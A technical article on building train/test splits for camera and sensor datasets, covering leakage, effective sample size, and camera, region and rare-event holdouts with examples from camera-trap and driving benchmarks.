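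Recordings from people have the same problem. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examined the UCR archive, a standard collection of 128 time-series datasets, and found that in 41 of them the test set was not independent of the training set. For 65 datasets, there is not enough information to check whether the sources were separate. One dataset uses muscle signals to recognise hand movements, and all five people appear in both the training and test sets. This overlap would be right for a task such as recognising which of the five people made a movement, provided that the test used a new recording session.

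The size of the effect varies a lot, even between similar datasets. *When Cell Crops Share a Parent* (2026) studied images of single cells cropped from larger microscope images. In one dataset, accuracy was 90.48% when the crops were split at random and 78.40% when all cells from a slide were kept together. The gap was the same in a control with training sets of equal size. In another dataset, accuracy fell only from 97.14% to 96.18%, though the error rate was still a quarter lower with the random split. Readers therefore cannot apply a standard correction to a score from a random split.

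### Assigning whole groups and leaving a gap

The remedy is to divide the recordings into groups, keep each group within one set, and leave a time gap between blocks from one stream that would otherwise be adjacent. The right grouping depends on what will be new when people use the model. If a vehicle counter will be tested on future traffic at familiar junctions, each group can be an hour or a day of recording. If it will be tested on new junctions, each group has to contain everything from one camera. For tests on views hidden by a bus, each group should contain at least the whole passage of one bus.

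Groups often have to be larger than single files. *Video Individual Counting and Tracking from Moving Drones* (Fan, Wan and colleagues, 2026) cuts long drone videos into clips but treats all clips from one video as the same scene, because they usually show the same or nearby areas under similar conditions. *GOOSELoc* (Deuser, Mortimer and colleagues, 2026) divides off-road driving data by place instead of by drive. It divides the area into a grid of 1 km squares and assigns everything recorded in a square to the same set. A search over possible assignments keeps the sets similar in season and in the share of paved roads. The paper cuts drives where they cross from one square into another, and reports that this contact between neighbouring squares had no significant effect on the results.

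A shared source causes leakage only if recognising it helps the model predict the label. Vieira and colleagues mention bearings that start out healthy and later develop a fault. A model cannot determine whether such a bearing is currently healthy just by recognising it, so including the bearing in both the training and test sets may even make the test harder.

A time gap between training and test frames matters when both come from the same camera. If the first 45 minutes of an hour go to training and the rest to the test, the last training frame and the first test frame are one second apart. The designer could instead train on the first 40 minutes, discard the next five and test on the last 15. The gap should be long enough for the traffic to change, which probably means several cycles of the traffic lights. Plotting the similarity of two frames against the time between them would help the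 designer choose its length. A short gap won't keep the same parked cars out of both sets, though, because they may stay for hours.

Long blocks waste fewer frames than short ones. Sixty alternating one-minute blocks have 59 borders, each of which needs a gap of discarded frames, while two half-hour blocks have only one. But with only two blocks, a single traffic jam can dominate the test set. CityCam's published schedule avoids both problems because the recorded hours are at least two hours apart, so a designer can assign whole hours to each set without discarding any frames. Assigning whole days is safer still, and some camera-trap datasets put odd days in one set and even days in another.

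Frames from the same scene remain related even when they are separated in time. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) compared three splits for a network that separates surface colour from lighting. The score for surface colour, in decibels (higher is better), was 17.65 with random frames, 17.28 when the network trained on the earlier part of each scene and was tested on the later part, and 16.16 on entirely new scenes. Splitting by time removed only a quarter of the difference between random frames and new scenes, because characters, materials and lighting persist within a scene. The paper treats the time-split score as inflated, which is right if the network will be used on new scenes, but the time split is the more relevant test for a fixed camera.

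After splitting, the designer should search for remaining near-copies. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a study of camera traps in the UK, grouped images by the event that triggered the camera or, where the files did not record this, sometimes by ten-minute periods. Fixed periods can still separate two frames of one animal, for instance at 10:09:59 and 10:10:01. The researchers therefore compared each validation and test image with the training images using two measures of similarity, and found no near-copies. Between 16% and 18% of the images shared a camera view with a training image but showed a different animal, which is acceptable for testing on known traps but not on new ones.

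A developer who enlarges the training set with altered copies of images, such as mirrored or brightened versions, should make those copies after the split. Otherwise a copy of a test image may end up in the training set. The developer should also use only the training set to compute any averages for rescaling the data.

### How common are these splits?

Farajpoor and Narimani (2026), in *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience*, audited 137 studies that apply machine learning to floods, wildfires, droughts and other hazards, mostly with satellite data. They recorded which kind of split each study used for its headline test, meaning the one behind its main reported result:

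| Headline test | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 48 | 35.0% |
| Held-out event | 31 | 22.6% |
| Held-out time | 27 | 19.7% |
| Held-out region | 25 | 18.2% |
| Held-out block of land | 7 | 5.1% |
| Held-out sensor | 2 | 1.5% |

A study can hold out both a region and a period, so the same study can count in more than one category. Random splits were the most common type but not the majority, and 98 of the 137 studies (71.5%) included at least one out-of-distribution test. Farajpoor and Narimani accept random splits for questions about familiar conditions, but object when researchers use the results to support claims about a new event, place or sensor.

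Very few of these studies made new sensors their main test, which is relevant to anyone who plans to replace a camera or satellite. This low figure does not mean that models fail on new sensors. The sample comes from keyword searches on climate hazards, so the shares may be quite different for traffic cameras.

### How many independent samples are there?

Even without leakage, a test set can have far fewer independent samples than frames. If a tree hides part of the road from one camera, thousands of frames will contain the same kind of error, and each new frame adds little information about how the model performs elsewhere.

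A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. Suppose there are N frames in equal groups of m, the error of a single frame has variance σ², and the errors of two frames from the same group have correlation r. Frames from different groups are independent. The average error within one group then has variance (σ²/m)(1 + (m − 1)r), where the term with r comes from the pairs of frames that tend to err together. Averaging over all N/m groups divides this by N/m, which gives (σ²/N)(1 + (m − 1)r). An average over n independent frames would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

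n = N / (1 + (m − 1)r).

For 20,000 frames from five cameras, m is 4,000:

| Correlation r | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 |
| 0.001 | about 4,000 |
| 0.01 | about 490 |
| 0.1 | about 50 |
| 1 | 5 |

These values of r are illustrative, not measured from CityCam. The right value depends on the model, the score and the cameras. The formula also treats all pairs of frames from one camera alike, although frames a second apart are more similar than frames from different days. Still, the formula shows that even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large.

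Adding frames from the same cameras hardly increases the effective sample size, which cannot exceed the number of groups divided by r. For five cameras and r = 0.1, this limit is 50. Increasing the test set from 20,000 to 80,000 frames from these cameras would leave the effective sample size at about 50. Taking the original 20,000 frames from ten cameras would double it to about 100.

The dependence between frames also affects training. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives. This raised the score by up to 24.9 points on the original split, but by at most 0.7 points when the test places were separate from the training places. The extra frames therefore mainly helped the model on streets it had been trained on.

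### Confidence intervals and repeated draws

Suppose a model's average errors at five test cameras are 2.0, 2.4, 3.0, 3.6 and 6.0 vehicles, with 4,000 frames from each camera. The overall average is 3.4. If the errors of single frames have a standard deviation of 4, and a researcher treats all 20,000 frames as independent, the 95% confidence interval is 3.4 ± 0.06. But the aim is to estimate the error at new cameras, and the sample contains only five cameras. Their averages have a standard deviation of 1.57, which gives a standard error of 0.70 and, with the usual allowance for a small sample, an interval of 3.4 ± 2.0. The narrow interval would overstate how precisely the model's error is known, since the error at a sixth camera could easily be much lower or higher.

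For scores without a simple formula, such as AUROC, researchers often use the bootstrap. They draw a new sample from the test set with replacement, recalculate the score, repeat this thousands of times and report the range of the middle 95% of results. With sensor streams, they should draw whole cameras, each with all its frames. Farajpoor and Narimani recommend resampling events or river basins instead of neighbouring pixels. With as few as five groups, the bootstrap tends to give intervals that are too narrow, so researchers should also publish the results for each camera.

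The unit to resample depends on the claim. If the claim is about future days at the same five cameras, the unit would be the day. When comparing two models, it helps to calculate the difference in their errors at each camera first, since a difficult camera usually raises the error of both.

The choice of held-out cameras also adds random variation to the results. There are 252 ways to divide ten cameras into five for training and five for testing, and the three or five runs of Camera-Shift cover only a few of them. Ciampi and colleagues' comparison used one of the 120 ways to hold out three cameras from ten. If training many models is impractical, a designer can at least run each draw twice, swapping the training and test cameras, so that every camera is in the test set once.

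Repeated draws reuse the same ten cameras. Two random test sets of five share 2.5 cameras on average, so their results are not independent. Evaluating on all 252 possible test sets would remove the variation from which cameras are chosen for testing, but not the variation from which ten streets are in the dataset.

For weather, there may be only one group. The OOD set of Weather-Shift has about 2,500 images, but they all come from one afternoon, and the three cameras recorded the same rain. The images can show how a model did on that day. For a claim about rainy days in general, they count as one observation, and no confidence interval is possible because one day gives no information about how much rainy days differ. The effective-sample-size formula doesn't solve this, since estimating r requires several days. Using the same afternoon in more papers would not add rainy days, just as many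 papers that test models on one flood do not amount to tests on many floods, an example from Farajpoor and Narimani.

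## How is a split made by holding out cameras, and what does it test?

A camera holdout estimates how well a model would work on a camera installed later. Such a camera has a new background, viewing angle and local light, and often different hardware. For example, some camera traps light up animals at night with infrared and others with a white flash, so the same species can look quite different.

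The mix of subjects also changes from camera to camera. In *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021) counted the species at each of the 323 cameras in iWildCam, the camera-trap dataset in the WILDS benchmark. It has 182 classes, but no camera recorded more than 24 of them, and half recorded fewer than five.

This gives a network the same kind of shortcut as guessing a street's average traffic from its background. Suppose 90% of the animals at one trap are coyotes and 90% at another are rabbits. A network that recognises the two backgrounds and always predicts the animal usually seen there is right 90% of the time. At a third trap, where the two species are equally common, the shortcut is right 50% of the time. If the first two traps took the same number of images, coyotes and rabbits are equally common in the whole training set, so comparing overall species frequencies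 would not reveal the problem.

### Building the split

1. List the devices, with the dates, labels and number of images for each.
2. Merge devices that share a view or a site.
3. Draw the test cameras at random, and then the validation cameras.
4. Divide the recordings from the remaining cameras by day into a training set, an ID validation set and an ID test set.
5. Check that every camera in the ID test set also has images in the training set, and decide what to do with classes that appear only in a test set.

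A few cameras often supply a large share of the images. In iWildCam, the number of images per camera ranges from 1 to 8,494, with a median of 194. If the busiest camera were in the OOD test set, it would supply about a fifth of that set's images. A designer can keep one camera from having too much influence on the overall score by limiting the images per camera or by scoring each camera separately and averaging the results.

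*The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (Beery, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) mentions that biologists sometimes placed several cameras at one location. The dataset gives these cameras the same location number and different sub-location numbers. To test a model on new locations, the designer should merge the cameras at each location into one group and hold out whole groups. To test whether the model still works after a camera at a familiar location is replaced, the designer should hold out one camera and keep other recordings from that location in the training set.

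Koh and colleagues needed the last step when they built the WILDS version, because some cameras had so few days of recordings that all their images landed in the ID validation or ID test set. They moved these cameras into the training set. They also removed test images of species missing from training, so the benchmark does not test how a model handles a species it has never seen. A new site may well have such species.

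### Caltech Camera Traps-20

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, were among the first to test animal recognition at new locations. They chose 20 locations at random from 140 in the American Southwest. Staying in one region kept the animals and plants much the same, so that the main changes were in the background and the lighting. Their dataset, Caltech Camera Traps-20, has 57,868 images with 15 classes of animals, plus empty images. They divided it as follows:

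| Set | Locations | Days | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10 | even | 13,553 |
| ID validation | the same 10 | even | 3,484 |
| ID test | the same 10 | odd | 15,827 |
| OOD validation | 1 other | all | 1,725 |
| OOD test | 9 others | all | 23,275 |

The paper describes the ID validation set as 5% of the images from even days, but the published counts make it about 20%.

The researchers alternated days because a single cut-off date had added a seasonal shift. Vegetation and animals change with the seasons, and the model was trained on the earlier months and tested on the later ones. With alternating days, the training and ID test sets cover the same seasons, so the comparison with new locations is cleaner. However, the ID test days fall between training days, so the ID score may be too optimistic as an estimate of performance at the same trap next year.

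They trained a classifier on full images and another on images cropped to the animal. These are the shares of images it got wrong:

| Input | ID error | OOD error | Increase in points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full images, including empty ones | 20.83% | 41.08% | 20.3 | 97% |
| Full images, animals only | 19.06% | 41.04% | 22.0 | 115% |
| Cropped animals | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.4 | 140% |

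Cropping halved the gap in percentage points but made it larger relative to the ID error. A biologist correcting the mistakes by hand would care more about the gap in percentage points, since cropping saves about 21 corrections per 100 images at a new site. However, people drew the boxes in this experiment, and a user at a new site would need a detector to find the animals first.

Since the gap remained after cropping, the wide background cannot be the only cause. A crop still contains some background, and the angle, light and flash affect how the animal itself looks.

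Beery and colleagues found similar overall species frequencies in the ID and OOD test sets and concluded that the species mix probably does not explain the gap. This similarity rules out the simplest version of label shift, but not the shortcut with coyotes and rabbits, because each location has its own mix of species. They also saved two versions of each network, one chosen on the ID validation set and one on the OOD validation location, so the ID and OOD errors in the same row may come from different versions.

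Nine test locations is a small sample, and the size of the gap varies between studies. *Standing on Open Shoulders*, the study of UK camera traps, cites 2020 work in which accuracy fell from 95.6% at training locations to 68.7% at new ones. The error rate rose about sevenfold in that 2020 work and roughly doubled in the Caltech experiments.

### Finding animals is easier to transfer than naming them

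Beery and colleagues also trained detectors, which draw a box around each animal. A box was correct if it overlapped enough with a human-drawn box. On individual images, one detector's mean average precision fell from 77.1 at familiar locations to 70.2 at new ones, and another's fell from 77.6 to 71.4. If we define error as 100 minus this score, their error rose by about 30%, compared with 115% for the classifier on full images.

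Camera traps usually take a few images in a row, and biologists look through the whole sequence when one image is unclear. When the researchers judged each sequence by its most confident box, the first detector scored 84.8 at familiar locations and 84.1 at new ones, which nearly closed the gap. When they accepted a sequence if the best box in any of its images was correct, the scores were 95.0 and 92.1, and the relative increase in error was back up to 56%. The apparent size of the drop depends on the scoring rule, but it was at most seven points under any of these rules.

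A likely reason for the difference is that information about which species usually visit a site helps a network identify an animal but hardly helps it draw a box around the animal. This would favour a two-stage system, in which a detector crops the animal and a classifier identifies its species.

### Would more images close the gap?

The Caltech paper estimates that a model needs 20 times as many training examples to do as well at new locations as at familiar ones. The researchers plotted the error for each species against its number of training images and drew a line through the points. The line for familiar locations reached an error of 5.33% on cropped animals at 500 images, and the line for new locations reached it at 10,000. (Error here means one minus the area under the precision-recall curve, so these figures are not comparable with the table above.)

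The factor of 20 is very rough. The fitted lines have an average r² of 0.261, so they account for only about a quarter of the variation. Each point is also a different species, so the plot compares common species with rare ones and does not show the effect of adding more images of a given species.

In the paper's supplement, training on a quarter, half and all of the images from the ten training locations gave accuracies of 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4% at new locations. Doubling the images from half to all gained only 0.4 points, so more images from the same ten sites would probably not close the gap, despite what the fitted lines suggest.

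When Beery and colleagues trained on 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 locations, performance at new locations was stable beyond two. They judged this from the same kind of loosely fitting line, which could easily hide a modest benefit from adding locations. More locations should still help, because a network trained on many backgrounds gains less by relying on any one of them, and Beery and colleagues expected the gap to narrow with far more than ten.

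Repeating the experiment with two other validation locations gave about the same error at the test locations. This is reassuring for the dataset, although three locations are a small sample.

### iWildCam: the same test with hundreds of cameras

The iWildCam competitions have used new camera locations for their tests since 2018. Koh and colleagues based the WILDS version on the 2020 competition. It has 203,029 images from several countries, about a third of them empty, and the training set contains 129,809 images. The scores of the standard classifier on all four evaluation sets are more informative than the test scores alone:

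| Set | Cameras | Images | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID validation | from training | 7,314 | 48.8 | 82.5% |
| OOD validation | 32 new | 14,961 | 37.4 | 62.7% |
| ID test | from training | 8,154 | 47.0 | 75.7% |
| OOD test | 48 new | 42,791 | 31.0 | 71.6% |

Accuracy is 19.8 points lower at new cameras on the validation sets, but only 4.1 points lower on the test sets. The model is the same and the team assigned the cameras at random, so this difference comes from which cameras and days landed in which set. Which new cameras are harder also depends on the score used, since accuracy is lower on the validation cameras and macro F1 is lower on the test cameras.

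Koh and colleagues give two reasons. First, the share of empty images varies between cameras, which affects accuracy, and the validation cameras have fewer empty images. Second, macro F1 is an average over the species that occur in a set, so it changes if a rare species happens to be present. Even 32 or 48 cameras appear to be too few for a stable estimate of the gap, and estimates from benchmarks with five or ten cameras, such as CityCam's Camera-Shift, should be even less stable.

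The team also tried three training methods that use the camera labels and are meant to learn features that work across cameras. CORAL, which pushes the features from different cameras towards the same average and spread, raised the OOD macro F1 from 31.0 to 32.8 but lowered the ID score from 47.0 to 43.5. The other two methods had OOD scores of 23.9 and 15.1, worse than standard training.

Part of the reason may be that the mix of species differs between cameras. If one camera mostly sees turkeys and another mostly sees impalas, the features of their images ought to differ, and forcing them to match could remove information about the species. Irie and colleagues suggest that the link between cameras and species may cause trouble for such methods, but they did not test this.

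### Choosing a model for cameras it has not seen

If developers choose settings by the score on familiar cameras, they may favour a network that relies on familiar backgrounds. Koh and colleagues compared this with choosing on the 32 OOD validation cameras:

| Settings chosen on | ID test, macro F1 | OOD test, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ID validation cameras | 47.2 | 29.8 |
| OOD validation cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |

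The gain of 1.2 points at new cameras is small and could be chance, since the standard deviations over three runs were 0.6 and 1.3. The same comparison on tissue images from different hospitals gave a larger gain, from 65.8% to 70.3% accuracy at an unseen hospital, but those results varied more between runs.

From the same training runs, Irie and colleagues picked one version of the network by its accuracy on the OOD validation cameras and another by its macro F1 there. The version picked by accuracy was more accurate on the validation cameras (66.6% against 64.1%) but slightly less accurate on the test cameras (68.6% against 69.0%). Both groups of cameras are new to the model, but they also differ from each other, so doing well on one doesn't guarantee doing well on the other.

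Two versions of one network are weak evidence for a general rule, but the result fits the earlier table, where accuracy differed by nine points between the two groups of new cameras. A designer with enough computing power could train several times, leaving out a different group of cameras each time, and choose the settings with the best average result. This bases the choice on many more cameras than a single fixed group would.

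Irie and colleagues also checked the network every 1,000 training steps instead of once per pass through the data, and kept the best version. This alone raised the OOD validation macro F1 from 36.2 to 38.3. Some of this gain is probably luck, since more checks give more chances of a high score on the validation cameras. But it is about as large as CORAL's gain on the test cameras, so papers should state how often they checked their models and which cameras they used to select them.

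### Have newer models closed the gap?

Newer models do better at new cameras, but a gap remains. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, compared ways to adapt CLIP, a network pretrained on images with captions. These are some of the macro F1 scores on iWildCam:

| Method | ID | OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without iWildCam training | 8.7 | 11.0 | −2.3 |
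| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.2 | 35.6 | 11.6 |
| StarFT | 50.1 | 37.1 | 13.0 |
| SAE-FT (their method) | 49.6 | 38.1 | 11.5 |

SAE-FT discourages the network from adding features that the pretrained version did not use for an image. It has the best OOD score in the comparison, but its standard deviation at new cameras is 1.6, so its one-point lead over StarFT is uncertain. A larger CLIP model from December 2022 scored higher on the dataset, with 46 in Wizwand's list of published results, *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*.

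Without any iWildCam training, CLIP did slightly better on the OOD cameras than on the ID cameras. This suggests that the OOD cameras are not simply harder, though scores this low are weak evidence. Models that perform about equally on familiar cameras can also differ a good deal on new ones. Fine-tuned CLIP and the older classifier from the WILDS paper have almost the same ID score (47.2 and 47.0), but CLIP's OOD score is 4.6 points higher.

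An average over cameras can also hide large differences between sites. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, tested BioCLIP 2, a model pretrained on biological images, at 546 camera traps without training it for any of them. They made the task easier by giving the model a list of the species at each trap. Its accuracy, averaged over species, was above 90% at 161 traps but between 50% and 80% at another 162. Someone with a new trap would not know in advance how accurate the model would be there.

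Jeon and colleagues argue that ecologists care less about new sites than about whether a model stays accurate at the same site. They divided each camera trap's recordings into periods of about a month, trained on all the earlier periods and tested on the next one. Across 20 traps, average accuracy was 75.8% before any training on the site's images and 53.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. A training recipe that changed fewer weights and compensated for rare species raised accuracy to 82.2%.

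They attribute the poor result of ordinary fine-tuning to the small number of images of some species and to changes in animals and backgrounds from one period to the next. An in-distribution test with alternating days, like the one in the Caltech dataset, largely avoids such changes. It is a good baseline for measuring the effect of a new location, but it poorly predicts how a model will later perform at an old location. A project that will keep its old cameras and add new ones needs tests on both later months and new cameras.

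Classifiers can be highly accurate on new data. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) reports that a classifier of African wildlife reached 90.1% accuracy on datasets it was not trained on, with a 95% confidence interval of 89.4% to 90.8%. The interval was calculated by resampling whole camera sites, as the previous section recommends. Accuracy was similar in desert, savanna and woodland.

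The gap is hard to work out, however, because neither ID score is fairly comparable with the OOD score of 0.902. The OOD score is for whole images, where the system has to find the animal first. The classifier's macro F1 of 0.991 on ID data is for images already cropped to the animal. The full system had an F1 of 0.916 on ID images, but many of the detections counted as false were real animals that nobody had labelled.

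### Is it the place or the camera?

A new traffic camera is usually a different device on a different street, so an ordinary camera holdout cannot separate the effects of the device and the street. Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* by recording the same 115 drives in a driving simulator with 14 camera rigs (sets of cameras mounted on a vehicle). The streets, traffic and weather stayed the same, and only the number, position, direction and field of view of the cameras changed.

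Four models were trained to locate objects around the vehicle in 3D using one camera rig, then tested on another. The measure was the share of its score that each model lost on the second rig. Three of the models failed almost completely when the field of view differed from the one in training. So changing only the camera can make a model fail, even on the same streets.

The team also looked for a way to predict the loss from the rigs' specifications. Their formula matches each camera on one rig with a similar one on the other and adds up the differences:

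λ_t · (distance between positions) + λ_r · (angle between directions) + λ_f · (difference in field of view).

It then averages over the pairs and adds a penalty if the rigs have different numbers of cameras. After fitting the weights on variations of a single rig, Bader and colleagues used the formula to rank the losses between other rigs. The rank correlation with the actual losses was between 0.72 and 0.80 for three models, but only 0.10 for the fourth.

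They conclude that position matters most because λ_t is the largest weight, but the terms have different units, so the weights are not directly comparable. For the model BEVDet, λ_t is 2.43 and λ_f is 0.227. If the formula uses metres and degrees, widening the field of view from 65° to 90° adds 0.227 × 25 = 5.7, as much as moving every camera by 2.3 metres. With the other fitted constants, the predicted loss is about 89%, which agrees with the near-total failure in the experiment.

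Another of their tests supports this. Removing the field-of-view term lowered the correlation for BEVDet from 0.72 to 0.33, while removing the position term hardly changed it. For the model PETR, position was the more important term, so which camera property matters most depends on the model.

These results may not carry over to counting cars or naming animals. To place an object in 3D, a model has to use the object's position and size in the image to estimate its distance, and both position and size change with the field of view. A counting model does not need the distance, although cars would still appear larger or smaller in its images. The simulation also leaves out differences in lenses, colours and image sensors, which could matter more for a camera trap.

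With real recordings, a designer could approach the same question with two OOD test sets. One would contain new devices at familiar places, such as the extra cameras at some iWildCam locations. The other would contain new places recorded with a camera model that also occurs in training. Neither would separate the effect of the device from the effect of the place as well as the simulation does, since a second camera at the same site usually points in a different direction.

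### Holding out a whole region

A region holdout removes all the cameras in a country, state or city from the training set. It is a harder test than holding out individual cameras, because the test cameras don't share the climate, landscape and local habits of the training cameras. It also mixes together more possible causes of any drop in performance.

*The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (Beery, Morris and Perona, 2019) uses 143 camera locations in the American Southwest for training and 100 in Idaho for testing. The baseline classifier correctly labelled only 27.6% of the Idaho images. Five of the eight test classes, including moose and wolf, were missing from the Southwestern camera-trap images, so the classifier learned them from photographs people took and posted online. The low score therefore reflects the combined effect of new cameras, a new landscape and, for most of the test classes,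 a different kind of training image. It cannot be compared with the 41% error at new Caltech locations, where the species stayed the same.

The result is easier to interpret when the task is the same in every region. WILDS includes wheat-field images from 12 countries and tests on countries that are absent from training. Detection accuracy was 49.6%, compared with 63.3% when the training set included some images from the test countries. But a new region does not always cause a large drop. Koh and colleagues left BDD100K, a driving dataset, out of WILDS because object recognition did not get appreciably worse at new locations.

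A single region counts as one group, however many cameras it contains, and the result of a test on one group can depend heavily on which group was held out. On the hospital images in WILDS, the same kind of model reached 84.9% accuracy at one unseen hospital and 70.3% at another, which the designers had chosen because its images looked the most distinctive.

This also limits AccidentBench, a newer benchmark for videos of road accidents. Its *Out-of-distribution* page describes a test set of 1,573 clips from the United States and a training set of 454 other clips. AccidentBench keeps these sizes close to those of its ID version so that a difference in scores would not simply come from having less training data. This is a sensible precaution, but the result will describe a move to the United States, and a move to India or Brazil could give quite different results.

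Designers can learn more from a region holdout if they also test on new cameras in the training regions, as the study of map-drawing models did with new streets in familiar cities. The drop in performance from familiar cameras to these new ones shows the effect of an unfamiliar site, and any further drop in the new region shows the effect of the region.

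## How is a split made by holding out rare events?

A rare-event holdout estimates how well a model will perform when a camera used in training records something unusual. The training set contains only ordinary recordings.

The ordinary frames show the same street from the same angle, so the event is nearly the only difference. If a model miscounts by one vehicle on ordinary frames and by four when a bus is in the way, an unfamiliar background can't be the cause. Other conditions may still differ; for example, buses may run more often at busy hours, when counting is harder. Comparing each event with ordinary frames from the same camera and hour reduces this problem.

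The designer has to:

1. Define the event so that different annotators would mark the same frames.
2. Find its occurrences in all the recordings, including those meant for training.
3. Remove every occurrence from the training and ID sets.
4. Decide what to do with the frames just before and after.

### Defining the event

The rule "a vehicle covers at least 30% of the road for at least two seconds" is easier to apply than "a large vehicle hides part of the view", which leaves each annotator to decide how large a part must be hidden. The designer can check a rule by having two people label the same sample separately.

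The definition also determines which events the test leaves out. In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 20,000 clips of rare driving scenes in US cities. They accepted a scene only if something unusual made the car change its behaviour, for instance by braking or changing lanes. An animal at the roadside does not count if the car drives past as usual. Annotators can observe whether the car reacted, but the rule excludes hazards that the car should have reacted to and didn't, some of which may be the most dangerous.

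There is no common standard for "rare". *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) counts night driving as rare because 88% of its scenarios took place by day. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) built *WOD-E2E*, a dataset from the self-driving company Waymo, from scenes that make up less than 0.03% of driving.

### Finding the occurrences

The easiest way to find rare events is to use existing labels, such as the types of object in each image. This finds only what the annotators were asked to mark, and their mistakes carry over into the split.

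When recordings lack suitable labels, designers search them for rare events. Xu and colleagues combined a language model with rules that use the output of Waymo's detection and tracking software. One rule detects vehicles that cut aggressively across the car's lane. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of driving, the search selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that. Huang and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that interprets images and text, to rate the difficulty of more than 100,000 clips from 1 to 10. Experts then checked the clips rated 5 or higher and confirmed 81.72% of them.

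*The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) reports a search for rare events in written descriptions of driving scenes, which can't find events that the descriptions leave out. Each element of a scene gets a rarity score called the inverse document frequency, usually the logarithm of the total number of descriptions divided by the number that mention the element. An element in 10 of 100,000 descriptions scores 9.2, and one in half of them scores 0.7. A manual check of the top-ranked scenes left 1,000.

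The confirmation rates measure how many candidates were real events, not how many events the search missed. Misses matter more in a holdout than in a collection of rare scenes, because a missed event stays in the training set and is then no longer new to the model. They are also unlikely to be random, since a rule that relies on detection software cannot find an object that the software failed to detect. To estimate the number of misses, people can label a random sample of the frames that the search did not select. If 3 of 1,000 sampled frames show the event, a training set of 17,000 frames probably contains about 50 such frames.

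Missed events distort the ID test too. Suppose 12 of the 2,000 test frames labeled ordinary actually show the event. A detector that correctly flags 6 of them and wrongly flags 6 ordinary frames appears to have raised 12 false alarms instead of 6.

A third way is to look for recordings on which a model failed. This finds difficult cases quickly but makes comparisons between models unfair. Suppose models A and B each fail on 10% of 1,000 events, independently of each other. If the designer builds the test from the 100 events on which A failed, A scores 0% and B about 90%, although they are equally good. If A's failures were partly chance, retraining A with a new random seed would also raise its score without improving the model. A better use of failures is to identify which kinds of event are difficult. The designer can then collect all events of those kinds, including those the model handled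 well.

Selecting events with a model can cause a milder form of this bias. Huang and colleagues also test Gemini 3.1 Pro on their benchmark. If Gemini fails to detect the unusual element in a clip, it will probably give the clip a low rating, and the experts will never see that clip. The test may therefore lack some of the scenes that are hardest for Gemini.

### The frames before and after an event

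Suppose a bus hides much of the road for 20 frames and is partly in view for four frames on either side. If these eight frames stay in the training set, the model learns from partly hidden views, and the event is less new to it at test time. If they join the OOD set, they lower the AUROC, as the images from before the rain do in Weather-Shift. Discarding them separates the two sets most clearly but removes the start of the event, when a warning is most useful. A reasonable compromise is to exclude them from training and the main scores, and use them separately to measure how soon the model's uncertainty rises.

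Driving datasets usually keep some footage around each event. Huang and colleagues include ten seconds before and after the moment when the car has to decide what to do. *Beyond the Beep* (2026), on collision prediction, uses 888 nine-second test clips, each with the event at the six-second mark. Fixing the event's position makes the clips comparable, but if the training clips had the same layout, a model could learn when to raise the alarm from elapsed time alone.

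Even the first frame of an event can be hard to determine. Xu and colleagues asked annotators for the earliest moment when the event is visible, but also for a frame in which the car has already begun to react. These frames can differ, because a pedestrian may be visible for a second or two before the car brakes. In the later frame, the car's recent speed, which the models receive as input, is already a clue to the right decision.

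### Real changes to a street map

Many self-driving cars carry a detailed map of lanes and crosswalks, which becomes wrong when a city repaints a road. *Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021) introduced the first public dataset for detecting such changes. It contains 1,000 logs, each a recording of 30 to 90 seconds of driving in one of six North American cities. The map matches the road in the 800 training and validation logs, while each of the 200 test logs contains a real change. Lambert and Hays saved the real changes for the test set because such changes are hard to find.

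Three separate panels identified, confirmed and described each change. They considered only lasting changes to lanes and crosswalks, so traffic cones did not count. The changes in the test logs are unambiguous, so they are probably easier to detect than those a car would meet on the road.

Since the training logs contain no real changes, Lambert and Hays made artificial ones by editing the maps, for example deleting a crosswalk or adding a bicycle lane. A model that compared the map with the front camera view scored 84.2% on artificial changes and 72.3% on real ones. The score is the average of its accuracy on changed and unchanged frames, so guessing gives 50%.

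Another model, which received the map but no camera image, scored 84.4% on the artificial changes and only 54.3% on real ones. It couldn't compare the map with the road, so it must have learned to recognise edited maps. A designer who uses artificial events should run a similar check with a model that lacks information the task requires.

The rule for which frames belong to the event also affected the results. The camera model recognised 57% of the changed frames when every frame within 20 metres of a change counted, and 67% when only frames with the change in the camera's view counted.

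A later release, which Lambert and Hays (2022) describe in a revised version of the paper, has 799 training, 111 validation and 133 test logs. Its validation logs also contain real changes, which helps developers choose settings but means that real changes are no longer held out from development. Farajpoor and Narimani define a held-out event more strictly, as one not used in training or tuning.

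The training and test logs differ in more than the map, because Lambert and Hays chose the unchanged logs partly for interesting traffic and weather. Comparing frames within the test logs avoids this problem. In the later release, about 2,000 of the 5,900 test frames show a change, and the other 3,900, from the same drives, do not. Some changes also have a log of the same place from before the repainting, which gives the closest comparison, though the season and light may differ.

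*CoLT-Drive* (2026) instead isolates the event with controlled interventions that involve rare objects, and compares the results with 3,613 ordinary samples from 998 held-out clips. Interventions give more control than searching for real events, but they can leave traces of their own, as the map-only model shows.

### Holding out whole classes of objects

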